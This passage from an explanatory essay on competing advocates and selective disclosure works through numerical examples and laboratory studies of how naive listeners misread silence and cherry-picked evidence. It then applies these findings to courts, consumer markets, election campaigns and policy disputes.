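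Suppose a resort has two features, and the value of each to a skier is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10. An advertisement has room for only one feature, so a resort that knows her tastes shows her the one she will like better. Say that feature is worth 8 to her. If she is naive, she expects the other to be worth 5, the average, and values the trip at 13. If she is sophisticated, she realises that the other must be worth less than 8, so she expects it to be worth 4 and values the trip at 12.

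With a single resort, the naive skier can make the wrong choice. If staying at home is worth 10 to her, she goes whenever the resort shows her a feature worth more than 5, although the trip is better than staying at home on average only if that feature is worth more than 6.67. When two similar resorts compete for a skier who has already decided to travel, her mistake does no harm. If one shows her an 8 and the other a 6, she values them at 13 and 11, while a sophisticated skier values them at 12 and 9, so both choose the same resort. Hoffmann and colleagues prove that competition between evenly matched advocates always protects naive listeners in this way, because they overrate every option by the same rule and so still rank the options correctly.

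The guarantee is only that a naive listener will do as well as a sophisticated one, and both may still miss the decision they would make with full information. If each resort advertises only the feature the skier values most, a resort with features worth 8 and 1 to her beats one with features worth 7 and 6. Overall, the skier in this example picks the worse resort one time in six. She would do so one time in four if the resorts knew nothing about her and each advertised a feature at random, so targeting helps her. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore warn that a privacy rule that prevents targeting may leave listeners worse off when competition is strong.

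The protection depends on three conditions, which the same numbers can show.

1. The advocates must be evenly matched. Suppose only one resort knows the skier's tastes and shows her best feature, worth 7, while the other shows a random feature worth 6. She values them at 12 and 11 and picks the first. On average they are worth 10.5 and 11.
2. Doing nothing must not be the best choice. If each resort shows her a feature worth 6, she expects 11 from either and travels. The trip is worth 9 on average, and staying at home is worth 10.
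3. A single seller must not be able to set a personal price. A lone resort that shows her a 6 can charge her 1, because she believes that the trip is worth 11. She pays 1 for something worth 9 and gives up 10.

Personal prices do less harm when two resorts compete, and a naive skier may even gain from her mistake. The winning resort can charge the difference between her estimates of the two resorts. After seeing an 8 and a 6, a naive skier pays 2 and a sophisticated one pays 3.

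Hoffmann and colleagues extend their result to two evenly matched candidates who send personal messages to voters. Their model assumes that tastes vary from voter to voter, so a feature one voter dislikes may be another's favourite. It doesn't cover facts that every voter would dislike. A candidate who shows each voter the feature she likes best will never reveal such a fact, however many different messages he sends.

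### Lists, rounds and questions

A fixed list of questions deals with limited room and changes of subject. If the judge in the first example asks both advocates about all three attributes, she hears 2, 2 and 3 and picks A. If voters went through a list with fixed weights, Blue could correct the record on crime without making crime more important, and would gain 1.6 points. But the list has to record how large each difference is. A judge who only counted the questions each side won would choose A even if it were better by 1 on two attributes and worse by 3 on the third.

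Someone neutral should write the list of issues. The employers and the union could easily agree on an agenda for the minister that leaves out the cost to steel users. An official who had handled earlier tariffs would know that this cost is an issue, which is the advantage Dziuda finds in familiarity. An official without that experience can at least always ask who else pays for the decision, and ask those people what is missing from the list. The answers also need a common form, such as a figure or a yes or no, or candidates can blur their differences as Bush and Gore did.

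Longer debates are a less reliable remedy, because an extra argument can make the decision worse. Suppose A is better by 4, 1, 1 and 1 on four attributes, and B is better by 3 on each of two others, so A is better overall, 7 to 6. With one argument each, a naive judge compares 4 with 3 and picks A. With two, she compares 5 with 6 and picks B. With three the sides tie, and with four she returns to A. If she can't hear every argument, a short list of the largest differences, drawn up by someone who knows them all, will help her more than another round.

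Letting advocates challenge each other can save a lot of time, as with the list of burned machines in the warehouse case. Glazer and Rubinstein describe a similar procedure that makes no mistakes in their 32 cases. One debater must name three aspects that he says favour him, and his opponent wins only by proving that one of them does not. The listener hears at most one proof, but the opponent must be able to prove facts about every aspect.

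A right to question the other side helps when an advocate has run out of time. In the three-attribute example, A's advocate could use his one argument on the first attribute and then ask B's advocate how the options compare on the second. If B's advocate has to answer truthfully, the judge hears both 2s and picks A. The question is useless if B's advocate can change the subject without penalty, as Britain's party leaders did in 2024 when a debate moderator raised their silence about the public finances. The judge can prevent this by announcing beforehand that she will count any evasion against the advocate.

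## Which failure is most likely in courts, markets, elections and policy disputes?

Many of the failures described so far harm a naive decision maker more than a sophisticated one. Real judges, buyers and voters fall somewhere between the two, so which failures are most likely depends partly on how naive people usually are. The best measurements of this come from laboratory experiments.

### What people make of silence

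In *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2015) had 324 people, most of them undergraduates, play a game much like the machine seller's problem. A sender saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and either reported it or stayed silent. A receiver then guessed the number. The receiver earned more for an accurate guess, and the sender earned more for a high one. Everyone knew that if the receiver saw no number, the sender had chosen not to report it.

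If unravelling had been complete, every sender with a 2 or more would have reported it. Senders reported about 95 per cent of 4s and 5s and more than 80 per cent of 3s, but only 44.5 per cent of 2s and 11 per cent of 1s. Senders gained by hiding a 2, because receivers who got no feedback guessed about 2.25 on average when they saw a blank screen.

When Sheth repeated the game with one sender, the hidden numbers averaged 1.85 and receivers guessed 2.29 on average. A receiver who inferred nothing from silence would have guessed 3, so the average guess was 38 per cent of the way from the right answer to the fully naive one. The same calculation gives 28 per cent for a version that Jin and colleagues ran with numbers from 1 to 10.

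Receivers understood that senders hid low numbers, but they underestimated how often senders reported middling ones. In sessions where players switched roles without feedback, receivers thought senders had reported 28 per cent of 2s, but the true figure was 43 per cent. Many people who misread silence as receivers had used it shrewdly as senders, so people who are good at hiding facts may still fail to notice what others hide.

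Paying receivers ten times as much did not bring them closer to the best guess. Telling both players the true number after every round did, and receivers had almost stopped overestimating by the last 15 of the 45 rounds. Showing players how often each number was reported, near the end of the session, had no significant effect. Jin and colleagues conclude that buyers may learn what to infer from a seller's silence about a cereal's crunchiness, which they find out by eating it, but not from silence about the cleanliness of a restaurant's kitchen.

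### People who ignore what they cannot see

Enke tested how people handle missing evidence when they know the rule that removed it. He paid participants to estimate the average of six numbers that a computer drew between 50 and 150. Each participant saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed all the remaining numbers on the guessed side of 100, adding others only if there were fewer than three.

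In one task, the participant saw 150, guessed "above", and then saw 110, 150 and 110. The two missing numbers had to be below 100, so the best estimate for each was 70 and the right answer was 110. Averaging only the visible numbers gives 130. The median answer was 120. In a control group that saw a 70 in place of each missing number, the median answer was 110.

The average error is a poor guide to individuals, because 60 per cent of participants, judged by the approach each used most often, either corrected fully for the missing numbers or ignored them completely. Six practice tasks with feedback did not reduce the error, perhaps because six were too few. A short reminder to consider the numbers they could not see cut the error by about half, which suggests that many participants could make the correction but did not think of it.

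When one person decides alone, it matters whether she partly corrects for an advocate's silence or has some chance of correcting fully and some chance of not correcting at all. The planner who heard from a well-informed developer and poorly informed residents had an average squared error of 0.18 if she was sophisticated and 0.40 if she was naive. If she corrected 60 per cent of the way for the developer's silence, her error would be 0.21. If she had a 60 per cent chance of being fully sophisticated and a 40 per cent chance of being fully naive, her expected error would be about 0.27. Her estimates would lean towards the developer by 0.12 on average in either of these last two cases.

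### Hiding evidence or choosing it

Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026), in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, compared silence with selection in a single experiment on 414 students. An urn was equally likely to be red or yellow, and each ball in it carried a letter from A to D. The letter A appeared on 45 per cent of the balls in the red urn and 10 per cent of those in the yellow one. The sender knew the urn's colour and drew between 1 and 50 balls. He could show the receiver one of them in some sessions and up to three in others. The receiver then stated the chance that the urn was red, and the sender earned more the higher her figure was.

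When the sender had drawn one ball and showed an A, the chance that the urn was red was 82 per cent, and receivers' average estimate was also 82. A sender who has drawn 50 balls will almost always have an A, even from the yellow urn, so if senders show their best ball, an A is almost no evidence of which urn it came from. Receivers knew that the sender had drawn 50 balls, but their average estimate was still 64 per cent.

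| Balls the sender could show | Balls he had drawn | Share of places he filled | Receivers' average overestimate, in points out of 100 | Correlation between guess and truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 66% | 6.6 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 10 | 100% | 11.7 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 50 | 100% | 10.0 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 3 | 63% | 5.2 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 10 | 95% | 5.3 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 50 | 97% | 12.1 | 0.15 |

Receivers made errors of similar size whether the sender had hidden evidence or selected it from a larger stock. Selection did more damage overall because it was far more common. Senders with nothing to choose from left about a third of the places empty, while senders with 50 balls filled nearly all of them. These senders with 50 balls appeared very forthcoming, but receivers learned very little from them. A law requiring senders to fill every place would hardly affect them.

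Real advocates may select evidence more ruthlessly than these students did. In the last row, 17 per cent of senders tended to show poor balls when the urn was yellow, although this cost them money. Farina and colleagues call them "deception averse". Because of them, a good message was more informative than it would have been if everyone had picked their best evidence. Paid advocates probably include fewer such people.

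### Adding a rival in the laboratory

Sheth tested whether a second sender helps, using 173 participants at Nottingham. Two senders each received a number and decided separately whether to reveal it. The receiver guessed both numbers and named the sender she preferred, who then had a 75 per cent chance of being the one to earn money from her guess.

| | One sender | Two senders |
|---|---|---|
| 1s revealed | 7% | 9% |
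| 2s revealed | 25% | 41% |
| 3s revealed | 71% | 85% |
| 4s revealed | 91% | 98% |
| 5s revealed | 97% | 98% |
| Average hidden number | 1.85 | 1.62 |
| Receivers' average guess when they saw nothing | 2.29 | 2.23 |

Competition led senders to reveal their numbers more often, especially 2s and 3s, and receivers earned more as a result. But receivers were no better at inferring what silent senders were hiding. The hidden numbers were lower under competition, but receivers' guesses hardly changed, so they overestimated those numbers by 0.62 instead of 0.44.

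When one sender revealed his number and the other did not, receivers preferred the one who revealed it about 97 per cent of the time. The game encouraged this by paying them for accuracy. But a buyer who wants quality chooses the silent seller if the other seller proves that his machine is a 2. She values the undisclosed machine at 2.23, although undisclosed machines are worth 1.62 on average.

Zhang (2018), in *Strategic Behavior in Markets and Teams*, reports a less encouraging experiment, run with Stefan Penczynski on 160 students at Mannheim. Each seller had a product worth between 200 and 1,000 and ten genuine findings scattered around its true value, and chose which findings to show. The buyer then bid, and did best by bidding her honest estimate of the value. In the competitive version, each buyer could choose among four sellers.

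| | One seller | Four sellers |
|---|---|---|
| Findings shown, out of ten | 4.7 | 6.2 |
| Amount by which the average finding shown exceeded the truth | 75 | 46 |
| Amount buyers took off the average they saw | 67 | 14 |
| Amount by which buyers bid too much | 6 | 25 |
| Buyers' average profit | 40.5 | 42.7 |

With one seller, buyers allowed for nearly all of the selection. With four, they allowed for little of it, even though the findings shown by the sellers they chose were still 39 too high on average, and their profits barely improved. A later version of the study, *Disclosure of Verifiable Information under Competition* (Penczynski, Koch and Zhang, 2025), found that buyers became less sceptical merely because the description of the game called the situation competitive. The researchers suggest that buyers relax because they take competition as a sign of safety.

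In Sheth's game, a revealed number settles the matter, so more disclosure means fewer errors. But in the Mannheim game, a seller who shows six of ten findings has still chosen which six. Competition between sellers therefore seems better at getting them to disclose information than at stopping them from disclosing it selectively.

Neither experiment tests the guarantee for opposed interests, because no seller could prove anything about a rival. Boudreau and McCubbins's experts had opposed interests, but they could lie. Koch, Penczynski and Zhang (2025) conclude in *Adaptive Skepticism in the Face of Uncertainty* that fewer buyers may be naive when features of a real market prompt them to look harder.

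### Applying the checks to four settings

Almost everyone in these experiments was a student or another laboratory volunteer. They knew that the sender gained from a high guess and, in most cases, how much evidence he held, but a real audience often does not know these things. A voter who does not know how many studies a party has read will find it harder to allow for the ones it left out. Professional judges and officials may do better than students, but experience helped the students only when they quickly learned the truth.

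The table gives the failures that the evidence makes most likely in each setting, and the rest of the section gives the reasons.

| Setting | Likeliest failures | Sign to look for | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil trials | One side can't afford to find or prove the facts; experts make claims that the court can't check | One side has no expert of its own; experts dispute conclusions without naming a specific error | Fair on how jurors treat experts; mostly theory on unequal resources |
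| Consumer markets | All sellers keep quiet about a shared drawback; each shows hand-picked findings about his own product | Advertised prices that could not cover costs; test results with no mention of how many tests there were | The strongest of the four, with laboratory and field studies |
| Election campaigns | Each side talks about its own issues; parties avoid facts that embarrass them all | Little overlap in what rivals discuss at the same time; the same question unanswered by every party | Good on what candidates say; weak on what voters conclude |
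| Policy disputes | Nobody speaks for the people who bear the cost; one side commissions most of the studies | Every submission accepts the same convenient premise; most studies share a source of funding | Mostly models and single cases |

### Civil trials

A trial over money passes the first check better than any of the other settings, because a wrong award always gives one litigant a reason to object. The court also considers only a limited number of issues, and each side can answer the other. Facts that matter to outsiders are less likely to come out, since the parties may settle and seal the evidence.

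Whether a litigant can rebut the other side's evidence depends on what he knows and what he can afford. Suppose a manufacturer faces 200 similar claims and pays 15,000 for an engineer's report that it can use in all of them, or 75 per claim. An injured buyer who sues alone must pay 15,000 for his own report, so he will not commission one for a claim of 10,000, even if it would certainly win the case. The court then hears only the manufacturer's engineer, who has an incentive to stress the findings that favour the manufacturer. Discovery gives the buyer the manufacturer's documents, but he still lacks an expert to interpret them.

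An observer can suspect this failure when the same defence experts repeatedly appear against plaintiffs who have none. But a plaintiff may lack an expert because the claim is weak, so the observer would also need to check whether plaintiffs who share the cost of an expert win more often.

When both sides have experts, the most likely problem is that the court cannot tell which one is right. The research on jurors described earlier suggests that neither cross-examination nor an opposing expert reliably solves this. A warning sign is that the experts contradict each other's conclusions but neither identifies a specific mistake in the other's analysis.

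Few courts get the kind of feedback from which the receivers learned to interpret silence. Most jurors serve rarely, and even judges who have decided hundreds of cases seldom find out which witness was right. Judges may still be more sceptical than students because they have seen so many advocates, but none of these experiments tested judges. Models of how costs and unequal knowledge affect trials are detailed, but they do not show how often real trials are badly unbalanced.

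### Consumer markets

Sellers want to prove their own merits, and the law usually limits outright lies. Competition is therefore good at revealing simple facts that a seller can either show or hide, as Sheth's results suggest. It is worse at revealing drawbacks that all the products share, such as a hidden charge that every firm depends on.

An observer can detect hidden charges by comparing advertised prices with costs. If every firm advertises a price below what the service costs to supply, the firms must be making money somewhere else. An observer who doesn't know the firms' costs can instead look for a subject that customers of every company complain about but no advertisement mentions.

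Sellers also choose which facts to show about their own products, and rivals may be unable to prove the facts they leave out. Field studies find this in several markets. Jin and colleagues cite evidence that lower-ranked business schools are less likely to display their rankings, and report that most restaurants do not post their hygiene grades unless the law requires it. They also cite a study of eBay in which buyers paid less attention to shipping costs when sellers listed them separately from the price. Farina and colleagues cite research showing that mutual fund companies advertise their better-performing funds. These studies cover real firms and customers, but they measure naivety less cleanly than laboratory experiments do, because a restaurant, for example, may have other reasons for not posting its grade.

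Sellers in experiments quickly take advantage of buyers' mistakes. In an online experiment with 802 participants, Dertwinkel-Kalt, Normann and colleagues (2025) let sellers conceal the odds or highlight rare wins for products that work like loot boxes, the randomised rewards that players buy in video games. More than 80 per cent of sellers did at least one of these, and buyers became willing to pay up to six times the product's average value. A warning sign in real markets is a seller who quotes successes without saying how many attempts they came from.

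How much a seller's omissions matter depends on what is for sale. People who buy the same cereal every week find out what the seller left out and can change brands. People who buy a house, a car or a pension get little practice, and may learn about a defect only years later. Even buyers who learn may become less careful when they see many sellers competing. Ispano and Schwardmann found that a naive minority can do badly even when the other customers are sophisticated.

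### Election campaigns

Candidates for the same office want opposite results and usually know about the same public facts. But they can choose from a very large number of issues, and an advertisement or leaflet has room for only a few, as in the version of the urn experiment where the sender shows three of 50 balls. Each claim may be true and still tell the voter almost nothing about how the candidates compare overall.

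Candidates often change the subject when, in theory, they should supply the information their opponents leave out. Riker predicted this, and the low overlap in American congressional advertising suggests it. That evidence covers millions of real advertisements, but it is less informative about presidential campaigns or countries where television advertising matters less.

An observer can detect this failure by listing the subjects each side raised in the same two weeks and noting whether the sides answered each other. The second step is needed because both candidates can mention health care without addressing the same question.

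Parties may also share an interest in avoiding a subject, as Labour and the Conservatives did over the public finances in 2024. The overlap measure will not detect this, because neither side raises the subject. The sign is that every party avoids a question from an outsider, such as a research institute or a debate moderator. Most of the evidence comes from a few British elections and one institute, so it shows that the failure happens but not how common it is.

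The evidence on voters is much weaker than the evidence on candidates. Enke designed his experiment to resemble news sources that leave out stories that contradict their readers' views. If voters get their news that way, each side's omissions affect the people least likely to hear the other side's reply. However, his participants saw neutral numbers, and strong party loyalties might make people either more suspicious of the other side or less suspicious of their own.

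Voters also get poor feedback. They see how the winner governs but never how the loser would have governed. Because a single vote rarely decides an election, they have little reason to investigate. The experiment with higher payments suggests that stronger incentives alone might not help much.

### Policy disputes between interest groups

Interest groups arguing about a regulation, a subsidy or a tariff may disagree strongly and still share an interest that the absent public does not. In the steel example, the tariff cost steel users 160 million a year, which is an average of 2,000 per firm if there are 80,000 of them. Preparing a submission might cost a firm more than that, and the other 79,999 would benefit without paying. The largest users may still find it worthwhile, so the failure is most likely when the cost falls on many people in small amounts.

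One sign that rival advocates share an interest at other people's expense is that none of the people who will pay for the decision gave evidence. Another is that every submission makes the same convenient assumption, such as a low estimate of the cost to consumers, and nobody tries to support it. Agreement between rivals is reassuring only if one of them would have gained from disagreeing. In the 1997 tobacco settlement, the parties' shared interests clearly came at other people's expense, but this is a single case.

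The industry in question also tends to know more than its opponents and can pay for more research. Zhang mentions an influential review of trials on dietary cholesterol in which the egg or fish industry had funded 11 of the 12 studies. Funding does not make a finding false, but a naive official who averages the available studies gives the most weight to whoever could afford to fund the most research.

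Unlike voters, officials can accept long written submissions, take months over a decision and learn from earlier disputes which questions to ask. Much of the theory about competing advocates in policy disputes assumes an even more sophisticated audience that knows what each group wants and how likely it is to have evidence. Its predictions about silence may therefore fail when an official is only partly sceptical or has misjudged which side is better informed.

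An official who judges completeness by counting studies can also go wrong. In another version of the Mannheim experiment, sellers could secretly buy five findings beyond the ten that everyone knew about. They did so about a third of the time, and when they did, they most often showed exactly ten, which looked like full disclosure to a buyer who did not know about the purchase. An official who receives ten studies from an industry body would learn more by asking how many it had started.
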